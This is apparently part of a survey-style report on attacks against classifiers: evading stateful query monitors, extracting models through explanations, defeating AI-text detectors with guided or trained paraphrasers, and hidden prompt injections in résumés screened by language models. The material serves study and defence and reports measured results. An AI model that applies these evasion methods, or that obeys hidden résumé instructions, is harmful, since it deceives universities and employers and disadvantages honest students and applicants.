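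### Probing the monitor

An attacker whose query is rejected learns that the monitor found it too similar to an earlier one, and so can probe the monitor as well as the classifier. Later attacks do this. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe one called OARS, which adds random changes to its queries and adapts them to avoid rejection. To catch it, a monitor has to flag queries that are less similar to each other, which means flagging more innocent ones too. Lee and colleagues also got past Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack that exploited Blacklight's use of fingerprints, which give only a quick approximation of how similar two pictures are.

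*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off for Blacklight and another monitor, using up to a million ordinary pictures. Setting the threshold to catch more attack queries always meant flagging more innocent ones. The trade-off became worse as the attacker spread the queries further apart. An attacker can't spread them indefinitely, because the answers to widely spaced queries reveal less about the boundary near the original picture.

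Some innocent users also submit very similar queries, such as the owner of a security camera that films the same empty corridor all day. To tell them apart from attackers, Lee and colleagues look at how the classifier's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores that ordinary video frames shouldn't produce. In their tests, the method detected all the attack sequences with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an existing monitor. It also withstood OARS, but a 6% false positive rate is still too high for a provider that bans accounts automatically.

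All these tests used pictures, and Li and colleagues left language to future work. Text may be harder to monitor because many innocent texts are alike. Students answering the same essay question write about the same things, and job applicants copy the same résumé templates. A program can also change nearly every word of a draft while keeping its meaning. A monitor would therefore have to compare meanings, and would then flag many of these students and applicants.

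### Hidden scores, wrong answers and delays

A provider can also hide the scores and return only labels. Tests by Li and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this helps. They ran score-based and label-only attacks on the same classifiers and recorded how many queries each attack typically needed when it succeeded. The table compares the fastest attack of each type.

| Classifier | Median queries with scores | Median queries with labels only |
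|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2,994 | 3,968 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 760 | 957 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 3,066 | 12,625 |

Hiding the scores increased the number of queries by about 30% in two cases and fourfold in the third. These ratios are approximate because the attacks measure changes to a picture differently. They also depend on how good the available attacks are. NES has a version for each type of feedback, and on CIFAR-10 it needed 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with only labels. A later attack, HopSkipJump, needed only 957 queries without scores, which removed much of the benefit of hiding them. Hiding the scores also prevents honest users from telling whether they narrowly missed the threshold or were nowhere near it.

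A provider can instead keep the scores but add random noise to them, or occasionally return the wrong label. Lowd and Meek expected patient attackers to get round this by repeating their queries. In the earlier example, ten correct answers were enough to locate a threshold to within a thousandth. Suppose the classifier now gives a wrong answer to 10% of queries at random, which means one honest user in ten also gets the wrong decision. If the prober submits each query seven times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 0.3%. Seventy queries then have about a 97% chance of giving ten correct results.

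If the provider always returns the same answer to the same input, even when that answer is wrong, repeating an identical query doesn't help the prober. The prober then has to submit slightly different versions and combine the answers, which is less reliable close to the decision boundary. Giving wrong answers only near the boundary would affect fewer people, but their cases are also the hardest to decide correctly.

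Delays slow some attacks more than others. In a binary search, each query depends on the previous answer, so if every answer takes a day, ten steps take ten days. Most of HopSkipJump's queries test random changes and can be submitted together, so the attacker would wait only once for each batch. Honest applicants also face the same delay for each answer.

A provider can also wait before cancelling an account that makes a suspicious query. Cancelling immediately shows the attacker which query was responsible, which can help them learn how the monitor works. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting until the account's total number of queries reaches the next power of two, such as 1,024 or 2,048. They calculate that a cancellation would then reveal at most 4.4 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, compared with about 5.6 bits if it were immediate. But the account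 can keep making queries in the meantime, so an attacker who isn't trying to study the monitor might need only half as many accounts.

### Detectors that outsiders can't query

The most restrictive option is to let only selected customers submit queries. For example, a company that sells a text detector could limit access to teachers so that students can't test their drafts on it. This also prevents students who wrote their own essays from checking whether the detector is likely to flag their work by mistake.

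Closing access to a classifier doesn't stop an attacker from probing a stand-in. Chen and colleagues used a stand-in trained on the same pictures as the target. They altered photographs until the stand-in mislabelled them, then submitted each one to the target once. Depending on the method, 59% or 74% of the photographs also fooled the target. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the success rate was 19%. Real attackers seldom have the target's training data, so they would probably succeed less often.

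The researchers then trained the target on pictures altered to fool other models. This reduced the first two success rates to 16% and 14%, and the third to 1%. But the target's error rate on unaltered pictures, the kind honest users would submit, rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Refusing to answer near the boundary

Some classifiers can decline to decide. For example, a bank's fraud filter might accept a payment, reject it, or return "review needed" and pass it to staff. In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) asks which payments such a filter should leave undecided. The paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026, and its theoretical results deserve some caution.

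In the main example, the filter gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1 and accepts those below a threshold. It may leave 30% of ordinary payments undecided, choosing them either at random, regardless of score, or by how close they are to the threshold. If the scores of ordinary payments are spread evenly and the threshold is 0.62, the second rule leaves every payment scoring between 0.47 and 0.77 undecided.

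Suppose a fraudster knows the threshold and wants the filter to accept a payment that scores just below it. Under the random rule, each try has a 70% chance of success, so two tries are enough 91% of the time. Under the boundary rule, the filter never accepts such a payment automatically. The fraudster has to lower its score below 0.47 or convince the person who reviews it.

Combining the rules removes much of this protection. If the filter picks each rule with equal probability for each query, the fraudster needs about three tries on average. Even if the filter uses the random rule only one time in ten, about 14 tries are enough.

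Gaikwad also simulated an attacker who knows the boundary. The attacker always succeeded against random refusals and never against refusals near the boundary. But Gaikwad made the undecided band wide enough to cover 90% of the test cases, while the random rule refused only 30% of queries. A bank could not realistically send 90% of payments to its staff, so the result is weak evidence of how the two rules compare in practice.

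The boundary rule can help a fraudster who doesn't yet know the threshold. "Review needed" now means that the threshold is within 0.15 of the payment's score, whereas under the random rule it reveals nothing. Gaikwad analyses how many queries it takes to copy a classifier under each rule. The permitted error, ε, is the share of ordinary inputs on which the copy may disagree with the original. The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of possible classifiers is. For flat boundaries, it equals the number of features plus one. In the worst case, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to

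random refusals: d/ε

refusals near the boundary: d log(1/ε)

Halving the permitted error therefore doubles the queries needed under the random rule, but adds about one query per unit of d under the boundary rule. If d is 10 and ε is 1%, the formulas give 1,000 queries for the random rule and about 66 for the boundary rule, ignoring constant factors.

The fraud filter is an exception to this worst case. Each "accept" or "reject" shows which side of the threshold a payment is on, so a fraudster who can choose the scores can use binary search under either rule. With random refusals, the fraudster only has to repeat some queries, and needs about 14 to get ten answers. Gaikwad points out that labels alone are also enough for flat boundaries with many features if the inputs follow a bell curve or a similar distribution.

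Refusals help a prober most when labels reveal little. Suppose a filter rejects only payments in one narrow, unusual range. Almost every query gets the answer "accept", which doesn't help the prober find the range. If the filter also refuses to decide on payments near that range, the prober gets a hint of its location from much further away.

The gap between the two formulas is probably less general than the paper suggests. The proof of the d/ε rate assumes that the prober rarely submits the most revealing inputs, which is plausible only if the queries come from ordinary traffic. The proof of the faster rate lets the prober choose every input. It also assumes that the classifier's answer changes only once along certain known lines, so a binary search using only labels should work under the random rule too. The d/ε rate therefore seems to apply mainly to probers who cannot choose their inputs.

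The faster rate also requires the undecided band to be narrow compared with the precision the prober wants. If the band is wide, the prober learns from a refusal only that the boundary is somewhere nearby. The prober could find the edge of the band and work out the boundary from it, but only if the edge is sharp and its distance from the boundary is known. A wide band with blurred edges might therefore hinder people who know the rule as well as those still learning it. It would also make honest customers with borderline payments wait for a review, which the bank has to pay for.

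### What explanations give away

An explanation can reveal far more about a classifier than a refusal alone. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that would have received the opposite answer, for example "we would have approved your loan if your income had been $3,000 higher". This helps the applicant, but it also shows exactly where part of the classifier's decision boundary lies.

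Gaikwad compared copies trained on labels alone with copies trained on labels and counterfactuals, using seven classification tasks with flat boundaries. The copies trained with counterfactuals needed 5 to 200 times fewer queries to agree with the original on 98% of cases. The factor of 200 comes from two of the text tasks, judging whether a sentence was positive and whether a comment was toxic.

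According to the abstract, the factor of 200 is relative to a published label-only method, but Gaikwad measured it against randomly chosen queries. The published method, ActiveThief, chooses queries for which its copy's predictions are uncertain. Gaikwad tested it on only one task, predicting people's income from census data. The table shows how often each copy disagreed with the original on that task.

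| Queries | Labels, random queries | Labels, ActiveThief | Labels and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

With 200 to 1,000 queries, the copy trained on counterfactuals had a third to a sixth of ActiveThief's error. These experiments didn't test refusals near the boundary, which reveal less than counterfactuals do.

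In another respect, the experiments understate how much counterfactuals reveal about the classifier. The shortest path from an input to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so a single exact counterfactual gives both a point on the boundary and its orientation, which together determine all of it. The copies in the experiments needed many more queries because they were trained on counterfactuals as if these were ordinary examples.

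Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, had found the same problem with another type of explanation, the gradient, which shows how strongly each feature affects the score of a particular input. In a linear model, raising a feature by one unit always changes the score by that feature's weight, so the gradient is the list of weights and one explanation reveals them all. Lowd and Meek's attacker, who saw only labels, needed a separate search for each feature and learned the weights only relative to each other.

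Milli and colleagues show that gradients can reveal a simple neural network, even though the network's gradient varies from place to place. The network has a single hidden layer of h units, each of which switches on when a weighted sum of the features is positive. Between switching points, the network behaves like a linear model, so its gradient stays the same. The method picks a random line through the feature space and uses binary search to find a point where the gradient changes. The change equals the weights of the unit that switched, apart from the sign, which later queries determine.

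Under certain conditions on the weights, the number of queries grows in proportion to h log h and doesn't depend on the number of features. Without gradients, the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the number of features times h, because each answer is a single number instead of one for every feature. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, cites an experiment by Milli's group on a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. A copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries.

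Other explanations leak much less. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, explanations improved the accuracy of copied image classifiers by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points. Adding noise doesn't reliably stop the leak, and in another study simple changes to the explanations altered the copies' accuracy by at most 0.65 points. Turning explanations off is only a partial defence, because an attacker can estimate them from the classifier's ordinary answers or from a stand-in model.

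A lender with a legal duty to give reasons can't withhold them, but it can make them harder to collect by explaining only real decisions about identified applicants, and by naming the main factors without their weights. An applicant who is told that her debts are too high still learns what to work on, but someone trying to copy the classifier would need many such answers, each from a separate application.

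## AI-text detectors and automated rewriting, 2023 to 2026

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Education is one of the main markets for these detectors. The Markup (2025) reported that Turnitin licensed its software for detecting plagiarism and AI writing to more than 16,000 institutions with over 71 million students. A student can test a draft on a free detector before handing it in, and a language model can rewrite the draft in seconds.

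### How detectors score a text

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and text written by a model tends to contain more high-probability words than text written by a person. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, two free detectors from research groups, use these probabilities and need no labelled examples. An older method, DetectGPT, rewords a passage slightly and recalculates its probability. The probability usually falls if a model wrote the passage, because the original wording was already highly probable, and tends to change little if a person wrote it.

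Other detectors are neural networks trained on labelled samples of human and machine writing. They include a free RoBERTa detector that OpenAI released in 2019, a newer free one called MAGE, and the commercial products GPTZero and Pangram.

Both kinds of detector produce a score. To compare detectors, researchers often set each one's threshold so that it flags 1% of human texts, then measure the share of machine-written texts it flags. This share is the detection rate at 1% false positives.

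Turnitin sells access to institutions, so students usually can't test drafts on it. They use public detectors instead. A flag from a public detector never reaches the university, so it has no consequences for the student. Malware authors paid for private tests to get the same advantage.

The price of each score also matters for automated attacks. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts the list price of checking about 100,000 passages with Pangram at about $5,000, or 5 cents each. A student with one essay can easily afford that, but an automated attack may need thousands of scores. Most researchers therefore practise their attacks on open-source detectors, which anyone can download and query without limit.

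### Editing until the score falls

In the least automated method, a person changes some sentences, checks the score and repeats. This takes patience but no technical skill. A journalist at Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, spent a few days in 2026 trying to fool the detector Pangram and found in preliminary testing that it misidentified some AI-generated text. Researchers have measured automated attacks much more thoroughly than manual ones.

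A humanizer is a tool that rewrites machine-generated text so that detectors classify it as human writing. It saves students from editing the text themselves, and its developer can do any probing of detectors once for all customers. NBC News reported 33.9 million visits to humanizer websites in October 2025. The number of users must be smaller, since one person can visit many times, and some visitors may not have submitted a humanized essay.

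Advertising reaches students through social media. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) says tutorials for such tools are pervasive on TikTok and YouTube, and only some are labelled as advertisements. A version of the same article, The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), describes a video in which an influencer with 6.5 million TikTok followers promotes Grubby AI. Grubby AI combines a humanizer with an autotyper, a program that makes it look as if somebody typed the essay by hand.

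### Programs that choose among rewrites

A program can produce several rewrites of a text, score each one with a detector and keep the best, but part of the effect comes from the rewriting itself. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) tested about 14,700 machine-written texts on four open-source detectors. At a 1% false positive rate, the average detection rate was 45.0% for the original texts and 28.4% after a language model had paraphrased them without feedback. When a program made four paraphrases of each text and kept the one that the RoBERTa detector rated most human, the rate fell to 21.7%. Selecting among paraphrases therefore reduced detection by less than paraphrasing had. A language model that judged the writing gave both kinds of paraphrase about 3.8 out of 5.

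*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector's score to choose each token (a word or part of a word) as a language model paraphrases a text. The model proposes up to 50 possible next tokens, and the detector scores the text so far with each one added. The program keeps the token that makes the text look most human to the detector. A 300-token passage can take up to 15,000 queries, which would cost $750 at Pangram's list price.

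In the test, the program rewrote 2,000 machine-written texts using feedback from OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for that detector and four others that gave the program no feedback.

| Detector | Original text | Ordinary paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
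| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| KGW watermark | 100.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

RADAR's developers had trained it against a paraphrasing model, and ordinary paraphrasing slightly raised its detection rate. The last row concerns a watermark, a statistical pattern that a language model's owner builds into its choice of words. Paraphrasing with another model removes much of the pattern, even without feedback.

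The guided paraphrases lost little quality. Their average score from GPT-4o was 4.48 out of 5, compared with 4.75 for ordinary paraphrases.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers because good detectors all learn to recognize human writing in roughly the same way, so a text that passes one tends to pass the others. But most of the detectors that don't use watermarks were poor even before the attack. RoBERTa-Large missed 84% of the original texts, so a university would lose little if an attack defeated it. MAGE's detection rate fell from 77% to 14%, which is better evidence that probing one detector can defeat another that is reasonably good.

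### Models trained on the score

A developer can also use a detector's scores to train a rewriting model. Training takes many queries to the detector, but the finished model needs none. In an early demonstration, *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had the language model Llama-2 write two continuations of the same opening, scored both with a detector, and trained the model to write more like the one the detector rated more human. They used up to 30,000 such pairs (60,000 scored texts), or up to 10,000 pairs for commercial detectors.

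Nicks and colleagues measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher AI score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC covers all thresholds, so it can't be converted into a detection rate at 1% false positives. Training the language model for less than a day reduced the AUROC of the RoBERTa-Large detector from 0.84 to 0.63. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary web text, rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. Allowing a larger loss of quality reduced the AUROC to 0.30. In another test, with the loosest setting, the model wrote nonsense that the detector accepted.

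The model trained against RoBERTa-Large had uneven effects on commercial detectors. It reduced Originality.ai's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69 and Winston AI's from 0.53 to 0.46, but GPTZero's rose from 0.57 to 0.63 and Sapling's from 0.75 to 0.76. Nicks and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.15 across commercial detectors, but the average for these four is only about half that.

Some researchers advised against relying on detectors. In *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) object that training a language model to fool detectors leaves features of its writing style largely intact, so a detector that uses those features can withstand it. The full title also promises to explain how to change that style, which indicates that this defence has limits too.

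Ranganath and Ramesh built StealthRL, a paraphrasing model trained on the scores of two open-source detectors. Training made three passes through 10,000 texts, with eight rewrites of each text per pass, so both detectors scored 240,000 rewrites. The trained model rewrites a text once, without querying a detector. The average detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 45.0% to 2.4%. The rate for Binoculars, a detector not used in training, fell from 36.7% to 0.2%.

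StealthRL evaded detectors with rewrites that were worse written than ordinary paraphrases and often no longer made the original argument. The judge rated their writing 2.51 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the paraphrases, and their faithfulness to the original 2.64, compared with 4.06. On an automatic test of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, StealthRL scored 0.32 and the paraphrases scored 0.97.

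The results also suggest that a detector might catch many of these rewrites if it flagged extremely human-like scores as well as machine-like ones. Binoculars' AUROC on the rewrites was 0.055, which means it rated a random human text as more machine-written than a random rewrite about 94% of the time. Most of the rewrites scored at the extreme end of the human range. Flagging that end would also flag some unusual human writers.

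Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep the meaning under tighter control. StealthRL's reward adds a fixed weight for similarity to a much larger weight for evasion. Their method, called DEPO, instead solves this problem:

maximise average evasion, subject to: average similarity ≥ 0.85

Similarity here is BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token. DEPO gives similarity a weight λ and adjusts it after each training step:

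new λ = max(0, λ − η(s − 0.85))

where s is the latest average similarity and η sets the speed of adjustment. If the rewrites drift too far from the originals, s falls below 0.85 and λ rises, so the model has to attend more to meaning. Once s is above 0.85, λ falls and the model can concentrate on evasion again. As with StealthRL, the queries happen during training, when the detector scores a group of candidate rewrites for each text.

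DEPO's rewrites had an average similarity of 0.857, about the same as ordinary paraphrases at 0.854. At a 1% false positive rate, the MAGE detector, which supplied the training scores, flagged 92.2% of the original texts but only 4.3% of the rewrites.

All three groups tested the MAGE detector at a 1% false positive rate, so their results can be compared. Their starting rates differ partly because they used different texts.

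| Attack | Detector that supplied the scores | Original text | Ordinary paraphrase | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | RoBERTa-Large | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Cheng and colleagues | MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 4.5% |
| Ranganath and Ramesh | RoBERTa-Large and Fast-DetectGPT | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | MAGE | 92.2% | 72.4% | 4.3% |

These are the inventors' own figures. When Wang and colleagues tested the two earlier attacks, MAGE still detected 51% of the guided paraphrases and 21% of StealthRL's rewrites. Researchers have an interest in making their own attack look strongest, and the settings may have differed, so the true strength of the earlier attacks is probably between the two sets of results.

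The detector used in training also affects which detectors the model learns to evade. On another collection of texts, DEPO trained on MAGE's scores got 86% of its rewrites past MAGE and 65% past RADAR. When trained on RADAR's scores, it got 95% past RADAR but only 19% past MAGE. (These figures use a fixed score threshold, not a fixed false positive rate.) A student may therefore gain little from a humanizer trained against a different detector from the one checking their work.

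### Text that passes without practice

Xu and colleagues tested GPTZero and Pangram on text from models that had received no feedback from any detector. Chatbot developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, most of it written by people, and then train it to follow instructions. The researchers gave both versions of a Llama 3 model the first sentences of 256 human-written passages and had them continue. GPTZero's average probability of human authorship was 96.7% for the base model's text and 30.3% for the instruction-trained model's. Pangram's averages were 98.8% and 17.1%.

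This suggests that the two products mostly detect patterns in text that come from chatbots' later training. The results of Nicks and colleagues had already given slight evidence of this. Their Llama-2 was a base model, and before any training against detectors, GPTZero's AUROC for its text was 0.57, barely better than guessing.

Base models are bad at following instructions, so a student can't simply ask one for an essay. Xu and colleagues therefore trained models to turn a chatbot's paraphrase of a human text back into the original, using 11,757 pairs of such passages. They applied the trained model to each new text ten times in a row. Over these rounds, both detectors rated the text as increasingly human, while its meaning gradually drifted. Building and using the method requires no detector queries, although the researchers queried the detectors heavily to measure the results. They report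 average probabilities of human authorship, which can't be converted into a detection rate at 1% false positives.

One published example of the drift comes from a short news story about police officers who built a "crime scene" sandcastle. Both detectors gave the original a 0% probability of human authorship and the tenth version 100%. The language model that judged meaning gave the tenth version 9 out of 10. But that version moved an incident from 2016 to November 2018 and had the police force say it was "appalled", a word that doesn't appear in the original. A student would have to check every fact again, and automatic scores for meaning evidently miss such errors.

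Xu and colleagues also tried older attacks on the two commercial products, though not the guided paraphrases of Cheng and colleagues. Neither StealthRL nor ordinary paraphrasing fooled either product to a useful degree without losing too much meaning. Only DIPPER, a paraphrasing model from 2023, had a noticeable effect, and the new method did much better. The near-total success that researchers report against open-source detectors is therefore poor evidence of how well attacks work on the products universities buy. The new method didn't work on a closed OpenAI model that Xu and colleagues could train only through the company's service.

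Whether detectors can ever catch such text depends on how much it really differs from human writing. In 2023, Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection must become less reliable as the difference shrinks. Let d be the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then for any detector,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ d

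If d is 0.3, for example, a detector with 1% false positives can catch at most 31% of machine-written texts. The limit is no obstacle while d is close to 1, and d is still large for ordinary chatbot text, since detectors catch nearly all of it. For text from base models, d may be much smaller, or detectors may have been trained on too little of it. Xu and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right, and they expect commercial detectors to adapt to their method.

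### Retraining on humanized text

A company can adapt by collecting the output of humanizers, labelling it as machine-written and retraining its detector on it. Turnitin claimed in August 2025 that its detector could recognise text altered by humanizers, which it calls AI bypassers. According to guidance from the University of Kentucky, some other detectors have begun to estimate whether somebody has humanized a text.

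Training a detector to catch humanized text can also make it flag more human writing. Pangram says that several of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly but have this problem, and that it doesn't release them for this reason. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim. The trade-off is plausible, because humanizers are designed to produce text that resembles human writing. A detector that learns to flag a crude humanizer's awkward phrasing may also flag a person's.

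Retraining also has to keep up with new attacks. Ranganath and Ramesh point out that there are so many ways to paraphrase a text that a detector hardened against one may still miss another. RADAR, for example, withstood ordinary paraphrasing but not guided paraphrasing. But a detector company can buy and test every popular humanizer, while a student doesn't know which ones the university's detector was trained on. A submitted essay also stays on file, so the university could check it again with a later version of the detector.

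Defenders may do better with a detector trained on one kind of writing. Wang and colleagues trained a detector only on reviews of scientific papers and tested it on DEPO's rewrites of machine-written reviews. Its ability to tell human and machine writing apart declined less than that of the general detectors. A university could in principle do the same with its own students' essays, though it would need many that it knew were human-written.

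Companies can also check how a document was written. Pangram's Google Docs feature replays the writing process and shows whether the writer pasted in a large part of the text. An honest student can use this record as evidence. It is harder to fake by rewording, though autotypers are made to fake it.

### Independent tests of commercial detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is a University of Chicago audit of four detectors: GPTZero, Originality.ai, Pangram and an open-source RoBERTa model. According to Pangram's promotional *Case Studies* page, the sample was 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and 1,992 machine-written ones. They came from six genres: blogs, news, novels, résumés, restaurant reviews and Amazon product reviews.

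The audit let the user set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate they would accept, and compared how many machine-written texts each detector missed under it. Only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5%, or about ten of the 1,992 human texts, without losing accuracy. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Pangram's error rates were close to zero on medium and long passages, while GPTZero and Originality.ai flagged at most 1% of longer human texts. Humanizers could fool GPTZero and Originality.ai. According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, all three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages of under 50 words. The open-source model was much worse, and open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to a brief on the audit from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025).

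The research institute Epoch AI tested the three commercial products again in 2026, at their default settings. It used 495 human passages by 99 authors, all from before ChatGPT's release, and two kinds of AI text, one from simple prompts and one that imitated a particular author. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. No detector missed more than 0.7% of the text from simple prompts. All three missed more when the model imitated an author's style from samples. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, although a teacher who saw it might well have looked more closely.

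In both tests, the best commercial detectors made few mistakes with ordinary chatbot text and unaltered human writing, and the open-source detectors used in most attack research lagged well behind. But the audit contained no student essays, and Epoch AI's passages were blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Even with zero errors in 495 passages, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each author supplied several passages.

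### Students who test their own drafts

Students who wrote their own essays also probe detectors. NBC News found that some users of humanizers are students who say they don't use AI in their work and want to avoid a false accusation. Such a student pastes a draft into a free detector, sees a high score and rewords the draft until the score falls. Like the charity that reworded its newsletter, the student games the classifier only to correct a false positive. The rewording takes time away from the essay's content, and may make the writing worse if the detector flags plain, predictable sentences.

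The result may not carry over to the university's detector. Using AI for the rewording can even make matters worse for a student. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four small language models rewrite 1,800 human texts and ran the rewrites through open-source detectors, again at a 1% false positive rate.

| Text | Flagged by Fast-DetectGPT | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 1% | 1% |
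| Written by a person, rewritten by AI | 30.8% | 15.1% |
| Written by AI, rewritten by the same AI | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Written by AI | 91.2% | 93.5% |

By these figures, a student who has a language model reword a draft they wrote themselves raises their chance of being flagged from 1% to between 15% and 31%. Humanizers are designed to produce text that is flagged less often than an ordinary rewrite, but a detector trained to recognise their output might flag the student for using one.

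The second row also shows that a detector can't settle every case, however accurate it is. Binoculars missed 85% of the violations if a course forbids AI editing, but the 15% it flagged are false positives if the course allows it. The detector analyzes only the finished wording, whereas the rule may depend on who supplied the ideas.

Partly for such reasons, many universities tell their staff not to treat a detector's result as the only evidence of misconduct, and Turnitin gives its customers similar advice. Vanderbilt University went further and switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. Universities may also drop Turnitin for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The Markup reports that California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo ended its contract in 2024, saying too few staff used the software to justify the cost. The other California State University campuses kept the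 software, and the system's campuses have spent $6 million on it since 2019.

A ban on using the score alone protects students only if the other evidence is independent of it. Indicator describes a common complaint that people treat Pangram's statistical estimate as a definite verdict. A teacher who has seen a high score may find ordinary sentences suspicious and then count that impression as a second piece of evidence. Drafts, notes and a conversation about the essay are better checks, because a student who did the work can usually explain it. These checks take far more of a teacher's time than reading a score, while a humanizer saves a cheating student most of the effort of hiding it. The share of flagged students who are innocent depends on the detector's error rates and on how many students cheat.

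## Job applications and résumé screening, 2023 to 2026

A job applicant usually sends off a résumé, waits weeks, and gets a standard rejection or no reply, whereas a student can paste an essay into a free detector and see a score within seconds. Software often makes the first cut. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, cites a World Economic Forum figure that roughly 90% of employers filter or rank résumés with AI. Some of these screens use a language model, which reads the résumé alongside the job description and scores or ranks it.

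### Little to learn from a rejection

An applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether software rejected the résumé, a recruiter preferred somebody else, or the employer never filled the job. Interview invitations are also rare, so it takes many applications to find out whether a change to the résumé helped. Suppose one version gets an interview 2% of the time and another 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test, the applicant would have to send about 1,100 copies of each.

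Some applicants use résumé-scoring websites, which compare a résumé with a job advertisement and return a match score. Others ask a chatbot to judge the résumé, perhaps one that runs on the same commercial language model as the employer's screening software. Both tools stand in for the employer's classifier and give the quick, private feedback that employers don't. Other applicants apply for as many jobs as they can without seeking feedback.

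There is plenty of evidence that applicants use low-effort writing and apply in bulk, but very little that they probe screening classifiers. Paoli (2025), in *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’*, reports that applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year. A former recruiter told him that most of the CVs in a recent surge of applications were nearly identical, because AI tools had built them from the job descriptions. Applicants can do all of this without using a classifier's output to improve their next attempt.

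The clearest example of probing comes from a recent graduate who spoke anonymously to The New York Times. She applied for about 60 jobs with her normal résumé and got one interview. She then added hidden instructions for the screening software to her résumé, applied for about 30 more jobs, and got six interviews. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But other things may have changed between the two rounds, and newspapers are less likely to report cases where the trick failed.

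### Hidden text in 1% of résumés

A prompt injection is text that someone puts in a document to influence the language model reading it. On a résumé, it is usually invisible to people, for example as white text on a white background, but the software still reads it. It may be an instruction to rank the applicant highly or just a list of skills. Applicants hid keywords this way before employers used language models.

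*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement, covering 196,682 résumés dated 2019 to 2025 from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector looks for text that a person couldn't see, then uses a language model to assess whether somebody hid it on purpose. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text contained skills, experience or other professional content rather than instructions.

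Zhang and colleagues found none of the meaningless strings of text that automated searches against a language model tend to produce. Their findings fit their assumption that applicants can't query an employer's screen. Applicants can copy skills from a job advertisement without feedback, because the advertisement already contains part of the rule.

The 1% figure is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Zhang and colleagues call it a lower bound, but they estimate that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms. They checked 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text. A sample of 100 can't rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of such résumés, so the true share could be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

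*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the study, reports a sevenfold rise in the estimated number of such résumés between July 2024 and November 2025. The number grew because many more résumés were passing through hireEZ's system, but the share fell over the same period, from about 1.5% to 1.0%. In the data that go back to 2019, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

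Other published figures are much higher. Two companies gave The New York Times their own estimates, and *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reports a survey by its publisher, Greenhouse, which sells hiring software.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with deliberately hidden text, 2019 to 2025 | 1% |
| Greenhouse's estimate in The Star | Résumés with a trick, first half of 2025 | 1% |
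| ManpowerGroup's estimate in The Star | Résumés scanned with AI that contain hidden text | About 10% |
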